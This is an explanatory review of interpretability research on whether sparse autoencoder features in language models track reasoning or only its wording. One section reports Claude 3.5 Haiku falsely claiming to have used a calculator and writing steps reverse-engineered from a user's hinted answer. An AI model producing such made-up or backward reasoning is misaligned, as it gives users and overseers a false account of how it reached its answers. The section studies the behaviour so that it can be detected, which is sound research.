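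Across the whole adapter, Hu and colleagues found 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 for the prompt's formatting, about 2.5% of the total. They tested both sets by measuring how often the model wrote "wait":

| Features in the 7B model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without either set | 0.5 |
| Formatting set only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation set only | 1.5 |
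| Both sets only | 5.5 |

Without the two sets, responses were about half as long. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Subtracting the two sets' contributions from the real reasoning model also shortened its responses but reduced accuracy somewhat more.

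Compared with the crosscoder results, this is stronger evidence that training changed a particular computation, because the adapter works over thousands of tokens and the effect carries over to the original model. But a changed computation isn't necessarily a new concept. Hu and colleagues note that an adapter feature could reflect just a slight rotation in the direction of an MLP's output. Adapters also leave out changes to attention, though combining the reasoning model's attention with the base model's MLPs produced little sign of reasoning.

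### New features or different use of old ones?

The type of training may affect how many features are specific to the trained model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning had the models imitate complete written solutions, while reinforcement learning gave them feedback only on their final answers. Using crosscoders, the researchers found many features almost exclusive to the supervised fine-tuned models but very few exclusive to those trained with reinforcement learning.

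These were L1 crosscoders, so some of the exclusive features may be artifacts. Both comparisons used the same method, so artifacts don't obviously explain the contrast, but more of them could appear when a model has moved further from its base.

Shi and colleagues also found 50 features in the 4B model that were more active after reinforcement learning on five types of question outside maths. They tested these features on questions that only the trained model answered correctly. Setting the features to zero made it fail 14% to 46% of them, depending on the benchmark. Setting them to a high value in the base model made it answer 21% to 38% correctly. This suggests that the base model already had useful features that weren't active enough. However, the trained model started at 100% on these questions and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance could only move the scores in the expected direction.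 Random guessing among four or five options would also get 20% to 25% right.

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026), Yu, Ye and colleagues directly measured changes in feature use. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own reasoning and a teacher model scores every token. Three versions of the student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each learned from a different teacher. For each teacher, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 32,768 features on activations from a middle layer (block 14 of 28 in the student) of the original student, the trained student and the teacher.

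To get separate feature strengths for the two students, they used what they call a swap readout. They put one student's activation *h* in both student inputs and left the teacher's in place:

*f* = *σ*([*E*(before) + *E*(after)]*h* + *E*(teacher)*h*(teacher) + *b*)

They then repeated this with the other student's activation. Using each student's own encoder would be unreliable, because the two students' activations differ by only 7% to 12%, so training determines the sum of the two encoders well but leaves much of their difference random.

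The trained students had no features of their own and acquired none from their teachers. Between 98.2% and 99.6% of frequently active features changed in frequency by less than 20%. The largest changes came with JustRL, a teacher made by training the same student model with reinforcement learning. A "wait" feature became active 35% less often, close to the 34% reduction in the teacher, and a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often. With this teacher, average accuracy on three maths competitions rose from 41.6% to 56.6%, so small changes in how often features are active can accompany a large improvement in accuracy.

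The student could already reason at length before this training, so these results don't show how a base model first becomes a reasoning model. Yu and colleagues came closer to showing this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with and without a "warm-up" on 704 solutions written by its teacher. The warm-up added no features either, but it changed how often many existing ones were active.

They tested whether these changes mattered by adding them to the activations of the student without a warm-up and removing them from the activations of the student that had one. As a control, they assigned the same changes to the wrong features. The table shows accuracy on the same three competitions.

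| Student | Unmodified | Warm-up's changes added or removed | Changes assigned to wrong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warm-up | 18.6% | 21.3% (added) | 15.9% |
| With warm-up | 21.9% | 19.2% (removed) | 23.4% |

Both effects are in the predicted direction, and the control rules out a general response to disturbance. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 2.7-point gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0.

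Yu and colleagues think their warm-up added no features, unlike the fine-tuning in Shi and colleagues' study, because the warm-up solutions came from the same teacher and covered the same problems as the later training. The warm-up was also much lighter than that fine-tuning, and the two studies used different sparsity methods. Training L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the same pair of models would show how much the sparsity method matters.

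A crosscoder may also find no new features because it failed to represent them. Yu and colleagues' crosscoders left about 18% to 25% of the variance in the students' activations unexplained, and a rare new feature, such as one for a particular way of checking a proof, could easily be in that part. Because the students differ so little, competition for the crosscoder's limited capacity would also favour shared features.

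## Features active during written reasoning

Comparing two models can show which features became more active through training, but not what those features contribute to a particular chain of thought. To find that out, researchers have to track the features as the model writes its reasoning.

Written reasoning is harder to study than a one-word answer because an SAE processes one token at a time. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B generates about 3,900 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a competition maths benchmark. With 85 active features per token, an SAE for a single layer would produce more than 330,000 feature activations for one answer. A single reasoning step, such as giving up on an approach, can also take several sentences, and there may be no token at which one feature represents it.

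Written reasoning also contains the intermediate results. In the Dallas prompt, an active Texas feature is informative because the prompt never mentions Texas. Once a model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the feature will probably be active whether or not the model uses that fact. Similarly, a feature that is active just after "wait" may only be responding to the word, while one that is active just before may have helped to produce it.

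### Features near reasoning words

A simple way to shorten the list of features is to keep only those active around words people associate with thinking. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from words that are much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought than in ordinary written solutions. They removed words that are common in books, then used research on how people reason aloud to choose ten of the rest. Typical examples of this vocabulary are "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively".

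They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = *near* × *H*ᵅ − *elsewhere*

*Near* is the feature's average strength on tokens close to a reasoning word (from two tokens before to three after), divided by the total for all features. *Elsewhere* is the same share for all other tokens. *H* measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for a perfectly even spread. *α* is 0.7.

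Suppose a feature accounts for 0.1% of all activity near reasoning words and 0.02% elsewhere. If it is equally active around all ten words, *H* is 1 and the score is 0.08%. If it is active around only two of them, *H* is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.02%. A feature that responds only to "wait" has a negative score. The formula therefore excludes detectors for single words, but a feature for hesitant language in general would score highly.

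Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using equal amounts of ordinary chat and R1's reasoning. They inspected the 200 features with the highest scores and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

To test what these features do, the researchers steered the model with each one by adding its decoder direction at twice the feature's maximum strength. On MATH-500, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, and eight lowered it by 2 to 4 points. The researchers tested those nine on two more benchmarks, along with a feature that shortened responses. The table shows three of the nine. Accuracy is for the most common answer among four responses, and length is in thousands of tokens.

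| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 | 50.0% | 7.9 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 52.0% | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 51.0% | 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 53.0% | 7.5 |

According to the paper's summary, strengthening these features raises performance by 2.2% and makes reasoning 20.5% longer. Both figures are for MATH-500, but they come from different features. Strengthening feature 4395 produced the 2.2% gain with only slightly longer responses, while strengthening feature 16778 produced the 20.5% increase in length and a gain of 0.8 points. Feature 61104 produced the largest gain on the 30-problem AIME competition and made responses shorter on all three benchmarks. The results therefore don't show that these features help by making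 the model think for longer.

The gains are also uncertain. The largest, on AIME, is four more problems solved. On MATH-500, the researchers chose the features based on accuracy on that same benchmark, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

Galichin and colleagues also argue that the features exist only in reasoning models. They trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then continued training it with reasoning text, with the reasoning model's activations, or with both. They counted a feature as present if an SAE had one with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). None of the 46 features was present before the continued training, and 4% were present after training with reasoning text alone. After both changes, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which change came first.

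However, the SAE also had none of the 46 when used on the reasoning model's activations on ordinary text, even though the researchers had found these features in that model. An SAE can evidently miss a feature that is rarely active in its training text, so a feature's absence from an SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The result for the base model on reasoning text is more informative, though the SAE would also miss a direction that training had rotated. Crosscoder comparisons, which avoid some of these problems, have mostly found that reasoning training changes how often existing features are active.

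### Worked examples and thinking modes

Another approach is to compare the same model with and without a chain of thought. Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, using two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three problems with step-by-step solutions before the new question, while the direct prompt contained only the question.

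They read the residual stream at layer 2 on the last token of each prompt. They then replaced a set *S* of feature strengths from the direct run with those from the chain-of-thought run:

*f*(patched) = *f*(chain of thought) for features in *S*, and *f*(direct) for all others

The researchers decoded the patched list into an activation, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In the larger model, replacing just two features raised this log-probability by more than 3.2, making the correct answer about 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, the same procedure did not reliably help and often made the correct answer less likely.

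The two features were those whose strengths differed most between the runs, but in the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better. Chen and colleagues conclude that a chain-of-thought prompt spreads useful information over many moderately active features. But they describe the random features as a sample from the SAE's full set, most of which should be inactive in both runs. If replacing such features helps, the benefit may come from some other part of the procedure, such as passing the activation through the SAE. They also trained a separate SAE for each type of prompt. Feature numbers don't correspond across SAEs, so any swap between the two would have replaced features with unrelated ones.

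Features from the larger model also had better labels with a chain-of-thought prompt. The average correlation between a feature's actual activity and the activity predicted from its label was 0.056 with the worked examples and −0.013 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but both correlations are so close to zero that the labels had almost no predictive value in either condition.

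A more basic limitation is that the researchers read the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The experiment shows how worked examples affect a model's state before it answers. It is not evidence about whether the steps a model writes are the ones it uses.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (August 2026) compared activations from reasoning that a model had written. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B normally reasons inside a marked block before giving its solution. In the "no thinking" mode, the researchers kept this block empty, so the model wrote only the solution. They trained a separate TopK SAE on layer 13 for each mode.

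In thinking mode, the dominant feature, 4416, had an average strength of 73 to 75 on easy, medium and hard problems, and was active on intermediate calculations and phrases such as "let's see". In direct-answer mode, the strongest feature was active on mathematical formatting. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking uses a small, stable set of intense features, while direct answers use a broader set that varies with difficulty. However, the two modes also produce different kinds of text, one conversational and the other full of formulas, so separate SAEs trained on each would probably have different dominant features even if the underlying computation were similar.

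They then suppressed three of the most active thinking features, one at a time, while the model wrote inside the thinking block. Output became 107% to 454% longer and much more repetitive, and the model gave a properly formatted final answer in at most 10% of cases. Suppressing feature 28634 added 34 hesitation phrases per 1,000 tokens, while suppressing feature 4416 removed 19.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra length as compensation for a lost reasoning feature, and the missing answers as a sign that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features. A simpler explanation is that the model got stuck in a loop and rarely reached the point of answering. Removing one of the strongest features also removes a large part of the activation, especially if the feature helps reconstruct a massive activation. To distinguish between these explanations, they would need to remove other components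 of the same size.

### Reading a whole step

Some of these problems arise because a token is too small a unit. "Wait" can begin a correction, a repetition or a new idea, and the difference may be clear only from the rest of the sentence. Three recent methods therefore assign features to longer pieces of text.

RISE is the method closest to an ordinary SAE. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it as unsupervised in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. They split chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into steps at the line breaks. The SAE reads and reconstructs the residual stream activation on the line-break token at the end of each step. The idea is that attention has already gathered information about the step there. Because the SAE reads only these tokens, it has just 2,048 features, and they trained it on answers to 500 maths problems.

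Training needed no labels, but they were needed to find the features for a particular behaviour, so GPT-5 classified each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or something else. The features most active on reflection had similar decoder directions, as did those most active on backtracking. The two groups partly overlapped.

The researchers averaged the directions specific to reflection into a single direction *w* of length 1. They then changed how much of it the activation *h* contained at the end of each step:

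*h*′ = *h* + *αw*(*w* · *h*)

With *α* = −1 this removes the direction completely, and with *α* = 1 it doubles it. On AIME 2025, the average number of reflection steps changed steadily with *α*:

| *α* | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The same direction also worked on science and logic questions, although the SAE's training data came only from maths.

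Zhang and colleagues then looked for confidence, a behaviour that is hard to define by its words. They searched for the combination of SAE directions that, when added to the activations, made the model's next-token predictions most certain. Steering with the most important of these directions reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. Most of the checking may therefore have contributed little to the answers, but a test this small can't rule out a real loss of accuracy.

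These experiments clearly control the model's written reasoning. It is less clear that they control an internal process of reflection, because they intervened after the model's final layer. Only the conversion into token scores follows that layer, so a change there can affect later reasoning only through the choice of the next token. At the end of a step, that token is often "Wait" or "Alternatively". Making "Wait" less likely would reduce reflection even if the direction represented only a preference for the word. An intervention in a middle layer would be a better test.

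*What a step adds.* An activation at the end of a step also contains information from everything before it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, try to isolate what each step adds. Their encoder is a small language model that reads the problem, the previous steps and the current step, and turns them into one list of features. The decoder is another language model. It sees the problem and the previous steps, but has to reconstruct the words of the current step with the help of the features:

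loss = −(1/*L*) Σ log *P*(token *j* | context, features, earlier tokens in the step) + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

*L* is the number of tokens in the step. If a step repeats a number from the previous step, the decoder can copy it from the context, so the sparsity penalty discourages the encoder from storing it again.

To check that the features excluded background information, the researchers decoded them in the context of a different problem. Language model judges rated how independent the result was of the original background, giving average scores of at least 4.9 out of 5. In one example, swapping features between two solutions also swapped the order in which they performed the operations.

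The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict properties of a step from its features. For comparison, they used features from an ordinary SAE, combined over all the tokens in the step.

| Property | Always guessing the most common value or average | Ordinary SAE | Step-level SAE (Qwen) | Step-level SAE (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
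| Correctness, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Fits the previous steps, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Error in predicted length, GSM8K (tokens) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The large improvement on length is unsurprising, because the decoder needs information about a step's approximate length to reconstruct it. On correctness, which is a harder test, the step-level SAE did better on GSM8K, but the ordinary SAE was slightly ahead on MATH-500.

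The encoder used by Yang and colleagues reads each reasoning step after it is finished, including any mistake in it, and training has made the encoder different from the original language model. Its features therefore describe the text of a step rather than the activations that produced it, so the method can't establish the researchers' conclusion that language models partly know whether a step is correct while they are writing it. The features may still be useful for checking answers. Weighting 16 sampled answers by predicted correctness, instead of taking an ordinary majority vote, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama-3.2-1B.

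*Averages over longer passages.* Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, return to the model's own activations but average them over "chunks" of 32 to 512 tokens. For a chunk *A* with *L* tokens, the SAE's input is

*μ*(*A*) = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₗ) / *L*

where the last term is the activation on the chunk's final token. A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs *μ*(*A*) itself. A Cross-Chunk SAE instead predicts the average activation of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the language model has processed separately. Neighbouring passages usually share a topic but not their exact words, so this should favour features for meaning. A Joint-Chunk SAE does both.

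The researchers trained these SAEs on ordinary text, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In random samples of 1,000 features, a language model judged that 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features and 17.2% of features from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE represented a concept rather than a surface pattern.

The researchers also looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. For each kind, another language model wrote 500 passages. The researchers used 400 to choose a feature and 100 to test it. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature was active on at most 5% of ordinary documents. For the main test, the other model rewrote the passages to keep the reasoning but remove its typical words. For example, "The bridge is closed, so they turn round and take the ferry" describes backtracking without using "wait".

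The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while features from two kinds of token-level SAE detected less than 5%. This is the best evidence so far that an SAE feature can respond to a pattern of reasoning across different wordings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the token-level SAEs, because the rewriting removed the words their features had responded to. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real passages often lack such words.

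The test also used stories and explanations written by another model, not chains of thought from the model under study. A feature that is active on descriptions of someone changing plans might not be active when the model changes its own approach to a maths problem, and even if it is, it might not cause the change. Averaging would also make this difficult to test, because a feature for a 128-token chunk doesn't show whether the change of plan came before or after the words describing it.

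### Checking a step from its graph

Another way to study a step is to build an attribution graph, which shows how the step's features interact. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tests whether correct and incorrect steps have different graphs. The researchers replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder and built a graph for each step the model wrote. They chose an ordinary instruction-following model because the long searches of reasoning models would make individual steps harder to study.

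They removed the less influential parts of each graph and summarised the rest as a list of numbers, including the number of active features, their strength and influence, how densely they were connected, and the model's confidence in its output. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. A program labelled the steps in logic and arithmetic problems, and a larger language model labelled most of those in GSM8K.

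The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| Best other method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Best probe on activations | 53.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% |
| Graph classifier trained on a different task (best result) | 61.6% | 69.6% | 57.0% |

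The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods missed. But to catch 95% of the errors in GSM8K, the classifier would also have to flag about 80% of the correct steps. It transferred poorly between tasks, so there doesn't seem to be a general sign of faulty reasoning. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, but worse on logic (65.2% versus 75.9%).

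On arithmetic, most of the information was available without knowing how the features were connected. Leaving out the measures of how nodes were connected lowered the AUROC only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 88.3%.

A graph can also suggest what went wrong, unlike a probe's score. Asked to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and got the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

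The correction matches the feature's label, so it is better evidence than a general change in accuracy. But a last-layer feature acts very close to the output, so it may have caused the model to write a multiplication without causing it to lose track of the brackets. The researchers present these cases as a proof of concept and say the method takes too much computation for routine checking.

### Faithful, made-up and backward reasoning

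A reasoning step is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer, and a correct step can be unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues compared three short chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku whose text looked similar but whose attribution graphs were very different.

In the faithful case, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the square root was 0.8. The graph for the digit "8" contained features for the square root of 64, the expected calculation.

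In the made-up case, the problem contained the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily work out. It gave a value and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

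In the third case, the problem again involved a cosine, but the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote steps that gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, the "8" came from the user's answer and the multiplication by 5 that was still to come. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the user's answer. Interventions on the main groups of features supported this explanation.

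The model wrote "0.8" in both the faithful and backward cases, and each step looked like an ordinary calculation, so a reader couldn't have told from the text that the value in the backward case came from the hint. Researchers can test this explanation without looking inside the model by changing the user's hint from 4 to 3. If the explanation is correct, the model should then write 0.6.

The evidence that the model made up its answer is weaker because it depends on a calculation being absent from the graph. Error nodes could hide part of a calculation, and transcoders can misrepresent intermediate steps. However the model produced the number, its false claim about a calculator is good evidence that the written reasoning was unfaithful.

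Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to work backwards during pretraining. In text written by people, an answer already worked out is often right, so using it helps a model predict what comes next. This explanation is plausible, but the graphs don't test it.

Three chosen examples also can't show how often any of this happens. Each graph explains a single token, here one digit in a chain of thought a few lines long. To check a 3,900-token response the same way, researchers would first have to decide which tokens matter enough to trace.

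## Testing whether a feature tracks reasoning or only its wording

Reasoning text differs from other text in its wording as well as its inferences. Solutions to maths problems often contain phrases such as "wait", "let's check" and "we are given", which are rare in news reports. Many studies identify reasoning features by comparing activations on reasoning and other text or, as with ReasonScore, by measuring activations near reasoning words. Either method could select a feature that responds only to the phrases, just as a probe can appear to detect abduction when it detects only a benchmark's format.

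Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to distinguish features that track reasoning from features that track only its wording. They proved that, under simple assumptions, sparsity can favour features that track wording. They then tested features from six open models, and none met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

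### Why sparsity can favour a fixed phrase

The proof treats an activation on reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

*h* = *av* + *bg*

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength *a* and a fixed direction *v*. The second part, *g*, is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. Ma and colleagues treat *g* as random and spread evenly over *m* other directions, with an average squared length of 1. All the directions are at right angles to one another, and the SAE's decoder contains them all, so the reconstruction would be perfect without a sparsity penalty.

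An L1 penalty of weight *λ* shrinks every value by *λ*/2 and sets smaller values to zero, so a cue of strength *a* keeps *a* − *λ*/2. For the varied part, the theorem limits the average energy (squared length) that survives:

recovered energy ≤ *b*² × √(2/π) × exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = *λ*√*m* / (2*b*)

Suppose *b* = 1 and *λ* = 0.2, so values below 0.1 disappear. The varied part has a total energy of 1 however many directions it covers, so each direction has less energy when there are more of them.

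| Directions (*m*) | Typical size in each | Directions above 0.1 | Limit on recovered energy | Exact recovered energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 32% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

In both cases, a cue of strength 1 keeps a strength of 0.9, or 81% of its energy. The SAE would therefore have a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the rest.

TopK SAEs have a similar problem. They keep a strong cue in full but recover at most a fraction (*k*/*m*) × (2 ln(2*m*) + 2) of the varied part's energy, where *k* is the number of active features and *m* is the number of directions. With *k* = 10 and *m* = 900, that limit is 19%.

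The theoretical model simplifies real SAEs, whose decoder directions overlap and have to be learned in training. More importantly, it assumes that reasoning has no fixed direction of its own. If a language model had one direction for "abandon this approach", whatever the wording, the theorem would apply to it just as it does to "wait", and the SAE would keep it. The theorem explains how an SAE could lose reasoning that varies a great deal, but whether reasoning varies in this way is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

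### Choosing candidates and injecting words

The experiments covered 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. The reasoning text came from worked solutions to hard maths problems or from written reasoning about general questions, and the ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection that is mostly web text. Ma and colleagues cut all of it into passages of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest strength in each passage. They then ranked features by Cohen's *d*:

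*d* = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / standard deviation

The top 100 features in each main configuration had an average *d* of 0.68 to 1.04, conventionally considered a medium to large difference. But the two reasoning datasets produced very different lists. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared on both. General reasoning features should have overlapped more.

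For the injection test, the researchers found the tokens that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding short phrases. For each feature, they kept the method with the largest effect. The table shows how 100 candidates responded in four of the configurations.

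| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large effect (*d* ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Maths | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Injection activated 45% to 90% of candidates across the 14 main configurations and at least 43% in the others, which included three more models.

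These percentages include small effects, which are weak evidence that a feature is only a word detector. If activity followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a random injected passage activated the feature more than a random ordinary one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Large effects are stronger evidence, and their share in the main configurations was 23% to 66%.

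In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, injection raised the mean strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but it raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features or passages probably account for much of the apparent match in means.

The injection results are at least reproducible. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) describes a full rerun for the DeepSeek model in which 46 features had large effects, 12 medium, 21 small and 21 negligible, almost the same counts as in the table.

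### Counterexamples from a language model

Features that didn't respond to injected words might still respond to a style or sentence pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's most activating tokens and passages and asked it to guess what the feature detects. They tested up to 20 features per configuration. In each round, Gemini wrote five passages that fitted its guess but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases meant to keep the reasoning but change its form.

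A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature.

It judged none of the 248 features from the main configurations to be genuine reasoning features, and was highly confident about 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 features from the three additional models.

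In one test, a feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on first-person reasoning about Jane, who has seven stickers and gives four away. It was also active on a passage about someone who "effectively" and "comprehensively" stocked a break room with coffee, but not on a plain statement that subtracting four from seven gives the number of stickers left. The feature therefore depends on the style of the narration.

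Other counterexamples are less convincing. Another feature was active on a passage that split 63 × 400 into 63 × 4 and then × 100. One of its false positives described packing china by wrapping the plates separately and then cushioning the cups. Both passages divide a job into ordered parts, which is a kind of planning, so the feature could represent that process. The paraphrase of the multiplication passage left out the calculation and said only that powers of ten make large multiplications easier, so a feature for the calculation should have been inactive on it.

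The test is also strict, because three failures in as many as 50 attempts of each kind could mean an error rate of only 6%. In practice, the search usually needed two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind, so most features failed much more often than that. Running the same search on accepted features would help. If a well-tested feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also failed, the results would be weaker evidence about reasoning.

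### Steering with the top candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate features from the maths dataset, adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum strength. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
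| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering at this strength lowered GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, a large drop, although the paper's abstract describes the changes from steering as minimal. The steered score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Without random directions for comparison, we can't tell whether the features matter for reasoning or whether adding any vector of that size would have been equally harmful.

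Other studies have used steering to improve reasoning. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first selected features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranked them by how well they controlled the model. Steering with these features raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering one or a few features at the first generated token could make six models reason step by step when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

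Neither result contradicts Ma and colleagues. A feature that makes "wait" more likely can cause real backtracking, because the model continues from the word it has just written. The feature would then start the reasoning without representing it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), also treats steering a strategy and identifying its computation as separate achievements.

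### What the negative result covers

The result is strong evidence against the common shortcut of calling a feature a reasoning feature because it is more active on reasoning text. It is weaker evidence that SAEs have no reasoning features, partly because of how the study chose its candidate features.

Suppose a feature represents proof by contradiction perfectly, so it is active at strength 1 in the 2% of reasoning passages that use this method and never in ordinary text. The difference in averages is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so *d*, the ratio of the two, is about 0.2. The study required at least 0.3, so it would have excluded this feature. Ranking by *d* favours features that are active across much of the reasoning text, and recurring phrases are the most obvious thing for such features to represent.

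A model may pursue an approach for hundreds of tokens before giving it up, so a 64-token passage from the middle may contain neither the problem nor the mistake. The models were also reading existing text, so they could follow "63 × 4 = 252" without doing the multiplication. A feature that is active only when a model works something out might therefore have stayed inactive.

Wang and colleagues found a backtracking feature with chunk-level SAEs, which suggests that longer passages may help. But they too tested text that the model was only reading.

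Reasoning may also be spread over many features, a possibility that Ma and colleagues explicitly leave open. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests sets of features instead of single ones. It uses one SAE for both direct answers and chains of thought, which makes the feature strengths comparable. Copying over only the features shared by both was enough to largely reproduce the original answer. A set of features can therefore contain most of the information the answer depends on, but that information might be the answer's content rather than the process that led to it.

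### Do Texas and preeclampsia escape the objection?

These objections apply less to features for particular contents than to features for reasoning in general. A Texas feature should activate when someone inserts the word "Texas", so token injection wouldn't count against it. In the theorem's terms, Texas is also the kind of fixed direction that sparsity preserves.

The inference from Dallas to Austin doesn't require a feature for multi-hop reasoning either. It consists of connections between features, such as the one from "Texas" to "say Austin". Ma and colleagues tested only single features, so their result doesn't weaken the evidence that the swap to Sacramento provides for these connections.

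A narrower objection is that "Dallas" may activate the Texas feature in any sentence. A prompt could avoid the name by asking for the capital of the state containing the city where President Kennedy was shot. If the Texas feature were active before the answer, and replacing it with the California feature still produced "Sacramento", the word "Dallas" couldn't explain the result.

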